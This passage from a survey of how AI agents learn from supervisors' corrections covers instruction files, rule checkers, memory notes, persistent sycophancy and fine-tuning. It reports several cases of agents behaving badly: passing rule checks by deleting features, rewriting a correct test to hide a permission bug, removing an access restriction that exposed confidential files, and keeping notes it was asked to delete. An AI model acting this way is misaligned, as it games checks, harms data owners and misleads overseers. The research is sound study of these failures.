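| All the rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit scope and criteria, plus a checker | 70.1% |

The agents failed 45% of the checks even with all the rules in the context window, so forgetting cannot explain these failures. Zhou and colleagues call this the access–compliance gap. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan but did not follow it, while others treated it as less important than finishing the task. Agents using Mem0 did worse than those given plain rules, perhaps because Mem0 missed some preferences or because its records describe what the user likes rather than what the agent should do.

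Six models and 29 checks give only 174 judgements per condition, so the difference between 54.0% and 55.0% amounts to about two judgements.

### Rules that agents always or never follow

In a much larger study of real projects, *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) examined 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made in 268 projects with instruction files. They used a language model to write scripts that test whether a commit follows an instruction. Across the 2,053 instructions they could test, average compliance was 59.8%. The agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some.

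Many instructions had only one to three relevant commits, which makes an extreme result likely. But among those with at least five, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other. If agents had followed every instruction in a random 60% of commits, the share would have been at most

0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ = 8.8%.

Compliance therefore seems to depend heavily on the particular rule and project. If so, a system that follows a rule in the first few sessions will probably keep following it, and supervisors can concentrate on the rules it breaks.

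The method may exaggerate the pattern, though. The scripts inspect whole files, not just the changed lines, so one old violation could make every later commit to that file fail. When the researchers checked 94 scripts by hand, only 71.3% tested the instruction faithfully. The most common fault was requiring a literal example from the instruction file, such as a particular filename. A script with this fault could report that agents never follow a rule they usually follow. The study also has no comparison without the instructions, so some rules agents "always follow" may describe what they would have done anyway.

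### Turning a rule into a check

TellOnce tries to close the gap by attaching a check to each rule. If a user says, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed", the system stores the rule and a description of what to inspect. An edited comment passes if a reader could still understand the reason from it, even if the wording has changed. The check fails if the workaround stays but the explanation is gone. The check applies only to that project, and its result is "unknown" if the system has no copy of the original comment.

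TellOnce checks simple requirements, such as a word limit, with an ordinary program and uses a language model for those that need interpretation. Before activating a check, it generates three to nine examples, including compliance, violations and cases where the rule does not apply. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the expected answers, and the system then runs the check on all of them. If there is any disagreement, the system revises the check. After three failed rounds, it keeps the rule as plain text or, if the meaning is ambiguous, sets it aside. An active check can block an action before it happens or send a file or an answer back to the agent for revision.

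In the main experiments, language models with private lists of preferences simulated users and corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze the agents' memories and set new tasks without further corrections. On ClawArena, a set of tasks in which the available information keeps changing, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory broke at least one applicable preference in 100% of its answers. That share fell to 93.0% with Mem0, to 81.5% with PGMem, the strongest competing system, and to 39.2% with TellOnce. Scores on the tasks themselves hardly changed. On a set of travel-planning tasks, TellOnce reduced violations from 56.2% to 12.6%, and PGMem reduced them nearly as much, to 15.6%.

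Most of the improvement on ClawArena came from good written rules, which accounted for about 41 of the 61 percentage points by which violations fell. Checking and revision accounted for about 16. When the researchers gave Sol all of TellOnce's rules as plain text, violations fell to 58.7%. Selecting the relevant rules lowered the figure to 55.5%, and adding checking and revision lowered it to 39.2%. These are averages over only three simulated users, and the results varied a lot between them.

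Simulated users may also be easier to learn from than people. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulator with the recorded corrections of five researchers. The simulator was good at recognising when a person would object, but it identified the preference behind the objection in only 66.8% of cases.

*ZORO* (2026), a rival approach, attaches rules to each step of an agent's plan and has the agent give evidence that it followed them. With ZORO, Sol again broke a preference in every answer in the ClawArena test. But ZORO shows the evidence to a user, who reviews it and refines the rules, and the test tasks had no such user.

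Many rules can't have a reliable automatic check. Of 31 rules in another of Zhou's tests, 19 concerned things the system could not observe, and only 8 got a check that passed every example. Voria and colleagues had more success but faced the same limit. They found 8,726 explicit instructions to do something concrete and obtained scripts to check 4,123 of them. If 71.3% of those scripts are faithful, about a third of the instructions have a trustworthy check. An instruction such as "run the linter before committing" is clear, but the finished files do not show whether the agent ran it.

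### Passing the check by deleting the feature

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested a commercial checker that her company develops. She planted 31 rule violations in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects and had three Claude models repair them. A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept its feature. Giving the models the checker's findings raised the success rate from 26% to 69% for Haiku 4.5, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet 5.5, and from 45% to 93% for Fable 5.1.

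The checker gave the agents the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. Agents without the checker often had to infer the rule from the code, so the study does not show that a checker works better than a well-written note. Nine free code-analysis tools together found only 8 of the 31 violations, which shows that projects need checks for their own rules.

Agents also removed violations by removing the feature that contained them. Fable did this in 44 of 125 runs when it worked alone. The commercial checker warns agents about deleted files, and when Wynter turned that warning off, Sonnet removed features in 29 runs, up from 2. A supervisor who counts only violations would have recorded these removals as successful corrections.

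### Instruction files and task success

Following instructions more closely does not necessarily make an agent better at its tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had written instruction files. The agents worked with no instruction file, with a model-generated one, or, in the smaller projects, with the developers' own.

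With generated files, the share of tasks solved was 0.5% lower in the well-known projects and 2% lower in the others. With the developers' files, it was 2.4% higher. All three differences could easily be due to chance. Generated files increased the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files increased it by up to 19%.

The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which helps explain the extra cost. But the project overviews in most generated files did not help them find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that the project does not document elsewhere.

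The evaluation found better compliance than TellOnce did, but an instruction about which tool to use is easy to follow. A rule about cleaning up at the end is harder to follow because the agent has to apply it after a long stretch of other work. The evaluation also measured success by whether the code passed its tests, which many corrections don't affect. For example, an agent can delete every comment that explains a workaround and still pass. The evaluation is therefore good evidence against long, generic instruction files, but it provides little evidence about whether a specific correction keeps a mistake from recurring.

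Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found that context files had no measurable effect on success either, in 288 runs with two agents. The study used only 17 tasks, so it could have missed even a fairly large effect. In one near miss, the agent built a complicated optimisation but introduced a bug that no fact in a context file would have prevented. However, Claude ran the full test suite less often when a file warned that it took more than 20 minutes, averaging 2.44 runs per attempt compared with 3.67 without the warning.

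### Reusing the record of a corrected task

An agent can also carry over the record of an entire task, including its mistakes and their repair. *After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) tested whether correcting such a record makes it more useful. An agent first failed a task, and a simulated user gave feedback until the repair was acceptable. Agents then attempted a second, related task, some with no record, some with the record as it stood after the failure, and others with the corrected version. The study covered 3,300 runs in three settings and used several record formats.

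In the first setting, which used insurance and consulting workflows, agents succeeded on 42% of the second tasks when they started afresh, 23% when they had the full failed record, and 67% when they had the full corrected record. The other two settings shared a set of banking, law and consulting tasks, and the corrected record brought no comparable gain in either. When agents also inherited files from the first task, they succeeded on 44% of the second tasks starting afresh, 42% with the failed record and 41% with the corrected one. Without the files, the figures were 47%, 45% and 45%.

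Even in the first setting, the 44-point difference between the failed and corrected records overstates the value of a memory. Correction turned failure into success on 46 tasks, but agents that started afresh solved 22 of those. On those 22, the correction only undid harm from the failed record. An uncorrected record can therefore be worse than none, much as people with amnesia had trouble learning the right answers because their earlier wrong guesses got in the way.

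The corrected record helped most where tasks shared a procedure. For every customer, the workflows required agents to open a ticket, act on it and then close it. Agents broke this sequence in 55 tasks with the full failed record and in two with the corrected record.

In the banking tasks, a choice that was right for one request could be wrong for the next. One case involved discounting, which converts future money into its value today. An amount M due in t years is worth M/(1 + i)ᵗ at a yearly rate i. The second task explicitly asked for mid-year discounting, which treats money as arriving halfway through the year, so t should have been 5.5. But the notes from the first task described full-year discounting as approved by the user. The agent calculated both versions but chose the full-year one, t = 6, which gave 40.45 and 44.83 instead of 41.62 and 46.22. Agents with no notes got this task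 right, as did agents with the uncorrected record.

The approval was real, but it was for a different request. TellOnce includes a reminder that the user's current instructions take precedence over stored rules. Zhang and Lin suggest testing such a reminder against notes that state when each rule applies, but they have not yet done so.

Their results are also less certain than one might expect from 3,300 runs, because each condition ran only once per task and many tasks were closely related. When the researchers treated each group of related tasks as a single unit, none of their main comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In the workflow setting, the simulated user could see how the agent's result differed from the required one, so its feedback was probably better targeted than much human feedback.

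### Which corrections to write down

Written notes work best for facts the agent could not easily find elsewhere. They also suit procedures that a supervisor can put into words, such as looking a name up before using it. Either kind of note is worth wording carefully. Zhang and Lin recommend recording what changed, which requirement justified the change, and which inputs it depended on. A note for Nyechiel's agent might include an instruction to look up unfamiliar handles in the directory, an exception for names signed by the sender, and the reason that a wrong name misleads everyone who reads the brief.

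A worked example may help too. In two of the workflow tasks, the agent did not set a ticket's type to "task" when a summary told it to, but did so when it also received the steps of the accepted solution. Across that setting, adding the steps raised the success rate from 56% to 67%, though the difference is statistically uncertain.

Notes work less well for conveying taste and skill, which are hard to put into words. Limits still need to be enforced with a hook or by withholding a permission, because if one breach could do serious damage, 70% compliance is little better than 55%.

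### The work of maintaining rules

Somebody also has to maintain the rules. With the invented numbers from the model of supervision time, an error that occurs in 20% of sessions takes up an average of 3.2 minutes per session. A rule that prevents about a third of these errors, as plain rules did in the TellOnce diagnostic, saves about 1.1 minutes per session. If the rule takes 15 minutes to write and maintain, the supervisor recovers that time after about 14 sessions. For an error that occurs in 1% of sessions, it takes about 270 sessions. Writing a rule after every correction therefore wastes time unless many agents share the rule or the error is serious.

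People add rules much more readily than they remove them. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) links this to missing reasons, because without them nobody can tell which rules are still necessary. Notes also become outdated as projects change. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a survey of 356 projects in which 23.0% had instruction files with outdated references to code. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists contradictory instructions among the common faults, and quotes Anthropic's warning that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting rules.

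Researchers disagree about how much a long instruction file harms compliance. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* argues that models follow instructions less well as the number of instructions grows. But *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a 1,650-session experiment in which file length, instruction order and conflicts between instructions had no significant effect on compliance. Outdated rules are a problem either way, since an agent that follows its instructions perfectly will also follow the outdated ones.

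*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that every rule have an owner, a reason, a failure it should prevent, an event that triggers a review, and a condition for deleting it. The deletion condition is the hardest to apply because, when a mistake stops, the supervisor can't tell whether the rule is preventing it or a newer model would no longer make it. The only way to find out is to run some tasks without the rule and risk the mistake happening again.

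## When a stored correction is wrong or misapplied

Some notes are wrong from the start. Suppose Nyechiel had misread the directory and told the agent that Jane Smith's email handle belonged to John Smith. The agent stores the name, uses it in the next brief, and later writes a meeting summary that lists John Smith as present. A month later it builds a contact list from its summaries. The wrong name now appears in four places, and anyone who checks the brief against the summary will find the same name in both.

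### From a remark to a fact

An agent can also create a wrong note when the supervisor has made no mistake, by recording something as more certain than it was. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two agents stored after conversations in which the user had never responded to a proposal. When the agents stored a proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that repeatedly summarising memories added further errors, shifting dates and turning plans into facts. In one case, a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it.

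Even an accurate lesson can do harm in the wrong case, as the approved discounting method did in Zhang and Lin's banking tasks. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives more dangerous examples. After repairing ten outdated software tests, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a note advising agents to fix the test and leave the code alone. An agent with this note came across a correct test failing because of a broken permission check. It noticed the bug but still rewrote the test to accept deletions by a user with an unknown role. Without the note, it left the test unchanged and reported the bug.

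In another example, a note about deleting a scratch file led an agent, in all ten runs, to remove a step that restricted access to stored files. Removing it opened confidential case files to every reader on the account. The original requests were harmless, so a supervisor who approved each piece of work would have seen nothing wrong.

### Persistent sycophancy

Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. This is called sycophancy, and training can instil it. If a model has no memory, the agreement affects only one session. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, study what they call persistent sycophancy, in which an agent saves a claim it accepted from a user and relies on it in a later session. They ran their 1,600-task benchmark, PASB, with 16 models on two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which supply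 the software for tools and memory.

Each task begins with a five-message chat in which the user makes a questionable claim. The researchers then wipe the conversation, leaving only the agent's own notes, and ask three neutral questions in a new chat. In one task, the user insisted that people should keep and catalogue all their belongings and never throw any away, a method the user called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saved this method as a preference. When the user asked in the new chat for a decluttering guide for a client, without mentioning the method, the agent told the client to catalogue every item.

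Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four measures: whether it sided with the claim, used it in its reasoning, treated it as fact, or stretched it beyond its original scope. A run failed on a measure if any of its three answers scored at least 3. Averaged across the four measures, the failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. The threshold is fairly strict, since an answer could score 3 just by presenting the claim as one of two equally valid views.

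In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim as a stable preference, a fact or a procedure, which gave it more authority than the user had. In 25.0%, the agent left out of its notes that the claim was only something the user had said. One user called bankruptcy a strategic "reset button" for business owners. An agent on OpenClaw saved this as part of the user's background and philosophy, and its later answers received the worst score on all four measures.

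The agents were much more likely to save a claim when it was phrased as a procedure for future tasks than as a passing opinion. The rate rose from 23% to 57% of runs on Hermes-Agent and from 7% to 77% on OpenClaw. Supervisors usually phrase corrections as instructions for next time, so an agent may be especially likely to save a mistaken one.

The notes probably account for less than the full difference of 32.5 points, because the researchers did not randomly assign which claims the agents saved. Differences between tasks or models can't explain the whole difference, since it was still 28.4 points between runs of the same task and 25.3 points between runs of the same model and framework. But agents mostly saved claims they had accepted, and an agent that accepts a claim in one chat may well accept it in the next without a note.

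An experiment with one model, MiniMax-M3, gives better evidence. The researchers firmly instructed it not to save such claims. On Hermes-Agent, the share of runs with a saved claim fell from 22.8% to 14.2%, and the failure rate fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. This suggests that saving the claims causes some of the failures. However, if saving a claim raises the failure rate by about 25 points, an 8.6-point fall in the share of runs with a saved claim should lower the failure rate by only about 2 points, not 6. The instruction also made the agent less likely to inflate a claim's status, which may explain some of the remaining drop.

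Newer models resist questionable claims much better than older ones. The failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6-Sol on Hermes-Agent, and from 53.5% to 12.7% on OpenClaw. Across the four model families with both an older and a newer generation, the failure rate fell from 75.9% to 40.8% in runs with a saved claim and from 47.3% to 16.8% in runs without one. But the gap between runs with and without a saved claim narrowed only from 28.6 points to 24.0.

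### Retracting the claim or editing the note

Mao and colleagues also tested what a user can do after the agent has saved a claim, again using only MiniMax-M3. The table gives failure rates on later questions in the same subject area, after two messages of each kind.

| What happened between the chats | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user took back the claim in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
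| The user asked the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The user told the agent to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

The differences look small partly because this model had saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of runs. Editing the note lowered the failure rate to roughly that of runs in which the agent had never saved the claim, while a retraction in conversation lowered it less than half as much. Yet about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after the requests to edit them. The agents may have qualified these claims instead of deleting them. A supervisor who asks an agent to delete a note should therefore check the file.

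Telling the agent to distrust all its notes worked best in this test, but the test contained only questionable claims. In ordinary use, the same instruction would also make the agent less likely to follow good corrections.

### The compliance trap

Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, measured both effects in agents that carry out tasks on simulated websites. They wrote notes with good advice and notes with plausible but wrong advice, matched in length and format. Their main analysis used 77 tasks whose outcomes had changed in earlier trials when an agent received a note, so the effects are probably larger than they would be on typical tasks.

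A language model judged whether the agent's first action followed the wrong advice. For the tasks where it did, the researchers calculated

loss = success rate without the note − success rate with the note.

| Model | Followed the wrong note | Success without it | Success with it | Loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 2.1 (−10.6 to 14.9) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% | 7.1 (−4.8 to 19.1) |
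| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% | 9.4 (−3.8 to 22.6) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 18.5 (3.7 to 33.3) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% | 25.5 (11.8 to 39.2) |

The models followed wrong notes at similar rates, but success fell most for the two most capable ones. This is partly because a model that succeeds on 23% of tasks cannot lose more than 23 points. The intervals are wide, and three of the five include zero. But Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test of 231 tasks, each built around a trap, where wrong notes lowered overall success by 9.5 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 26.0 for Gemini-3-Flash. Neither test included the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at rejecting bad advice.

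When a wrong note led the two Qwen models away from the course of action they would have taken without it, they returned to that course in only 7% to 15% of cases. The agents in this study followed wrong notes more often than Zhou's agents followed plain lists of correct rules, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

A warning to verify each note before acting on it had mixed results. For Qwen3.5-27B in the second test, it reduced the harm from wrong notes by 17.2 points but also reduced the benefit of good notes by 11.0. If w is the share of notes that are wrong, the warning raises average success only when

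17.2w > 11.0(1 − w),

which means that more than 39% of the notes would have to be wrong. A supervisor with notes that bad should probably delete most of them. A lower threshold would make sense where wrong actions do serious damage.

Chen and colleagues had better results when the agent first worked without notes and received them only if it failed. With good notes, Qwen3.5-27B solved 50.6% of the 77 tasks this way, compared with 41.6% when it had the notes throughout. This approach needs a reliable signal that the first attempt failed and a task that the agent can safely repeat, so it would not suit a task such as emailing a brief to a client.

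### Error reproduction

Deleting a faulty rule may not be enough, because the agent can derive it again from records of its own work. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction. When an agent follows a faulty rule, the record of that session contains the faulty actions. Later the agent looks through its records for lessons and writes a new rule with the same error. Deleting the original rule leaves both the record and the new rule in place.

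The researchers break the process into three probabilities. For each attempt to write a new rule, the chance of storing a faulty one derived from such a record is

P(the agent uses a record made under a faulty rule) × P(the new rule is faulty, given that record) × P(the system stores it).

If these were 50%, 40% and 80%, the chance would be 16%. A reviewer who rejected three quarters of the faulty rules before they entered memory would reduce it to 4%, and removing the affected records would reduce it to zero.

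Evidence that this happens in practice is limited. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as suspect if agents did at least five points worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings, rules derived from records made under a suspect rule were more often suspect, by up to 55 points. But agents may retrieve certain rules for harder tasks, and the published results do not show how many rules were in each group.

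*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) shows more directly how an error spreads in memory. An agent kept a running total of purchases, and after each purchase the system compressed the interaction into a short memory for the next step. The researchers planted a wrong subtotal at the start. In the longest chains, about seven of the eight later totals were wrong for both a Llama model and Claude Sonnet. When the researchers corrected the agent at the end, it rarely recovered the right total. A running total is close to a worst case, because each figure depends on the one before.

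Contrary evidence does not always remove an error either. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a text-based game whose memory placed it in the bathroom and listed an unknown substance in a metal pot. The game then reported that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. In the next version of its memory, the agent corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot, and the mistake about the room later came back. The researchers picked this episode after the fact, so it shows only that such errors can happen.

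A wrong record can also make an error harder to diagnose. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted values in an agent's memory and found that 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited the distorted record. When a model looked for the fault without being told that the answer was wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of these cases. A supervisor who asks the agent for its source may also be satisfied, because the agent can cite a record that supports its answer.

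### Keeping records and discarding rules

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Anti-Persistence, in which the agent keeps records of its past attempts and whether they succeeded, but no rules or summaries inferred from them. For each new task, it retrieves similar records and either uses them directly or writes temporary guidance from them, which it then discards. Past results help it choose between the two. A faulty conclusion therefore can't stay in memory as a rule, but actions based on it remain in the records and can still mislead the agent later.

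The researchers compared Anti-Persistence with seven alternative designs on household tasks, online shopping and school science, using three models. Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of task type and model, and averaged 59.9%. Keeping only records averaged 53.5%, keeping only inferred rules 49.0%, and keeping both 49.3%. In a more direct comparison, agents wrote the same kind of guidance but either kept or discarded it. Discarding it raised the success rate by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points in four settings.

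The only two cases where Anti-Persistence did not score highest were both with Gemma-4-31B. On the household tasks, Reflexion, an older method in which the agent stores written reflections on its failures, reached 98.0%, compared with 97.3% for Anti-Persistence. On the science tasks, keeping both records and rules reached 56.3%, compared with 54.1% for Anti-Persistence. Both gaps are small relative to the variation between runs, so these results are closer to ties than to clear losses.

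Discarding every rule also means losing the good ones. In a separate test on 30 tasks, an agent succeeded on 23% without any stored procedures, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones. That is about seven, twelve and six tasks, so correct procedures helped far more than wrong ones hurt. In one test, having another model review rules before storage raised success from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that kept only rules. But adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%, so passing review does not guarantee that a rule is useful.

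These agents learned from their own attempts, not from a supervisor, whose corrections are more like records than inferred rules. A reasonable version of the remedy would keep the supervisor's exact words and the case that prompted them, and let the agent work out how those words apply to each new task. This would have helped with the note about outdated tests, since the record would have shown that those tests really were outdated, but it would not help with John Smith, where the supervisor's own words were wrong.

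### Reviewing and deleting notes

Memory therefore gives the supervisor notes to check as well as the agent's work. Reviewing notes is worthwhile even if few of them are wrong. At the earlier example's 3.2 minutes per session, a wrong note that keeps causing one type of error wastes 160 minutes over 50 sessions. If a review takes one minute and catches 80% of wrong notes, it saves time as long as more than about one note in 128 is wrong. But if supervisors approve notes as carelessly as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, catching only 13.6% of wrong ones, the threshold rises to about one in 22.

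Supervisors are also unlikely to catch their own mistakes by approving notes of what they said. Somebody else has to review those notes, or the agent has to check them against a source such as the directory. A reviewer should also check when each note applies. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) describes a memory system that stores each correction with explicit conditions for using it. It reported harmful use of memory on 11.8% of requests that merely resembled the original one, compared with 27.6% for a rival system. Attackers can also tamper with an agent's memory, which is another reason to know who or what wrote each note.

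Tracing a note means recording where it came from. According to *MemShift* (2026), a note derived from other information should record its sources, the definitions it used and who wrote it, in enough detail for the system to detect when a change has made the note invalid. In the contact list, "John Smith" would link back to the meeting summary, the brief and Nyechiel's message.

Notes that were once right need an expiry or review date. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) found that agents often relied on outdated memories. One agent recommended a historical biography to a user who had moved on from non-fiction to contemporary novels. Adding a newer note may not solve this, because *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that an old memory can influence an answer even when the agent recognises the newer one. Taking the old note out of use is safer.

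Deletion is the hardest part because agents write notes from other notes. In a test run described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system produced 967 new memories from 2,795 conversation turns. Deleting an original message does not delete the memories derived from it, and the message's text may also survive in backups and history tables. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes withdrawing everything derived from a deleted or corrected source and restoring only what passes a new check. A system can do this only if it has recorded which memories came from which sources. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that systems that condense old notes into summaries have often destroyed that information.

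Deleting a wrong note also leaves the agent without information it may need. In *StateWise* (2026), agents completed 80.7% of tasks with a correct record and 45.3% after the researchers removed it, only modestly better than with a wrong one. Nyechiel would need to replace "John Smith" with "Jane Smith", not just delete the name.

The supervisor may also have to repair what the agent did while the note was in place. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) gives the example of a customer who returned defective headphones and wanted a refund. A faulty summary recorded that the customer wanted to keep the headphones and receive a replacement, which could lead the agent to open the wrong support ticket. Correcting the summary would not change the ticket, so someone would still have to find it and arrange the refund.

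## Fine-tuning on corrections

A written note works only if it reaches the context window and the agent acts on it. Fine-tuning can remove both conditions by changing the weights θ so that the model's output probabilities without the correction c, P(y | x; θ), move towards its probabilities with c in the context window, P(y | x, c; θ).

### From a correction to a training example

Suppose Nyechiel's agent gets a request, x, to list the people coming to a meeting, and one of them appears only as "jsmith". The agent writes "John Smith", the rejected output y⁻. After the correction, it searches the directory instead, which is the replacement y⁺. The training example should pair y⁺ with the original request and leave out the correction. Otherwise the model would learn to search the directory after somebody complains, which it already does.

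Sometimes a supervisor points out a fault, as in "You left debug files again," without providing a corrected version. A developer can then let the agent repair its work and save the repaired version as y⁺, as long as somebody has checked it.

The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, uses only the replacement. It adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −log P(y⁺ | x; θ),

where log is the natural logarithm. If the model gives the directory search a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.30. Raising the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.51.

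Direct preference optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both outputs as a preference pair. Its loss is

−log σ( β [ log( P(y⁺ | x; θ) / P(y⁺ | x; θ₀) ) − log( P(y⁻ | x; θ) / P(y⁻ | x; θ₀) ) ] ).

Here θ₀ denotes the original weights, which stay fixed for comparison, and θ denotes the weights being trained. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any real number to a number between 0 and 1. The constant β is positive, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original.

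Before training, θ equals θ₀, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training raises the probability of the directory search from 10% to 30% and lowers that of "John Smith" from 70% to 35%, the first ratio becomes 3 and the second becomes 0.5. The difference in brackets is then log 6, or 1.79, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.61.

However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it would be the same if the directory search fell to 5% and "John Smith" to 5.8%. The remaining 89% would go to outputs the supervisor never saw, such as "James Smith". Preference training can therefore suppress a mistake without teaching the right behaviour, and some developers add the supervised loss to prevent this.

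A single example also doesn't determine how broadly the model will apply the correction. The model could learn to look up only "jsmith", to look up every unfamiliar handle, or to stop writing names at all. To teach it to look up unfamiliar handles, a developer needs examples with other handles, and some where the sender signed the message and the agent should use that name.

### Self-Direction

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, October 2026) describes Self-Direction, a method in which the model writes the extra examples itself. The paper tests it mainly with Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights anyone can download.

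The agent first attempts a task with its ordinary weights. If a checker rejects the result, the agent receives only a general reason, such as a wrong answer or too many steps, not the right answer. The same model then reads the failed attempt and writes up to 24 examples of the procedure it should have followed. In one task, the agent had to list the filling ingredients from a recording of a pie recipe. It failed partly because it wrote "lemon juice" without specifying that it had to be freshly squeezed. The examples it wrote were exercises in careful extraction from other recordings, including an exercise in listing only the dry ingredients of a different recipe.

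Next, the system trains an adapter on these examples. Where the original model uses a matrix of weights W, the adapted model uses

W + BA,

where A and B are much smaller matrices. The system computes A from W and freezes it. Training changes only B, which starts at zero, so an untrained adapter has no effect. Each adapter trains at most about 0.02% as many numbers as the model contains. Building one took about eight minutes on average on a single high-end graphics processor, and the model spent most of that time writing the examples.

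The agent then retries the task with the adapter. If it fails again, the system unloads the adapter and gives the ordinary model one last try, telling it that an earlier attempt failed. The system stores the adapter in a library with a description of the task it came from. When the agent fails a later task, a router compares that task's description with the stored ones and loads the closest adapter if the match is good enough.

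On GAIA, a set of 165 research questions that require tools, the success rate rose from 38.8% to 55.8%. On Claw-Eval, which sets tasks in simulated email, calendars and business software, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 51.6% to 64.6%.

Extra attempts explain part of these gains. Self-Direction gets up to three attempts at each task, with a checker reporting each failure, while the starting figures are based on a single attempt. On GAIA, the final retry without an adapter produced 7 of the 28 additional successes. The ordinary model solved 49.7% of the questions in at least one of three attempts, so the lessons added about six percentage points to what three attempts alone would have achieved.

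A fairer test used 185 tasks that the agent had already failed, and allowed both methods two attempts each time a task came up. Self-Direction solved 18.9% of these tasks on all three later encounters, compared with 9.7% for plain retries. Of the tasks it solved on the first of these encounters, it solved 67.3% again on both the second and third, compared with 42.9% for plain retries. The lessons seem to last, but the agent still failed about four-fifths of the tasks on at least one later encounter. Each encounter repeated the same task, so the test does not show whether the agent would avoid the same mistake in a different task.

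The evidence on new tasks is mixed. Adapters from 28 easy GAIA questions raised success on 86 harder ones from 40.7% to 51.2%, while a second attempt without an adapter reached only 43%. But when Kansal and colleagues simulated a stream of GAIA tasks, retries with a stored adapter succeeded in only 41 of 282 cases (14.5%). In the repeated test, two attempts without an adapter had recovered about 22% of the old GAIA failures, so one such attempt should recover at least 11%. A stored adapter may therefore improve very little on a simple retry.

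Loading an unsuitable lesson does harm: when the researchers deliberately loaded the least similar adapter, the agent recovered only 9.6% of the initial GAIA failures, less than with a plain retry. The full method recovered 27.7%. Combining all the lessons in one adapter recovered at most 16.7%, which is a good reason to keep corrections separate. The router's choice of adapter is therefore important.

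A more basic limitation is that Self-Direction loads an adapter only after the ordinary model has failed the new task. Nyechiel's agent would guess another name, and somebody would have to notice before the lesson applied. This order protects the model's existing abilities, because a bad adapter can never spoil a first attempt. But the adapter can improve only the second attempt, so the supervisor has to keep checking the first.

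### When a person supplies the failure signal

Kansal and colleagues mention user reports as one way to detect a mistake, but their experiments used the benchmarks' own checkers to determine what had failed. GAIA's checker compares a short answer with a known one. Claw-Eval also uses a language model as a judge, which can be wrong. A workplace supervisor has no answer key and will sometimes reject good work.

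Let a be the agent's success rate, d the share of errors the supervisor catches, and f the share of correct results the supervisor wrongly rejects. The share of rejected results that were actually correct is

af / (af + (1 − a)d).

With d = 0.8 and f = 0.05, if an agent succeeds on 39% of tasks, about 4% of the corrections it receives are mistaken. If it succeeds on 95%, it receives far fewer corrections, but 54% of them are mistaken. After a false alarm, Self-Direction would prompt the model to find a fault in a correct attempt and write 24 examples of how to avoid it.

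The design limits the damage a false lesson can do. The lesson can affect only a retry, and an operator can delete its adapter without touching the others. Removing one bad example is much harder after a company has trained a single set of weights on thousands of corrections. Requiring a second person to confirm each correction before training would also help, especially once the agent is usually right.

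An adapter consists of millions of numbers, so nobody can review it by reading it. The system should therefore keep the examples used to train it, which a supervisor can read. The company can also use them to train a new adapter when it changes models, since an adapter works only with the model it was trained for.

### Products that learn from their users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on user feedback at a much larger scale. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a developer's next edit, which the developer accepts by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it with reinforcement learning, rewarding accepted suggestions and penalizing rejected ones.

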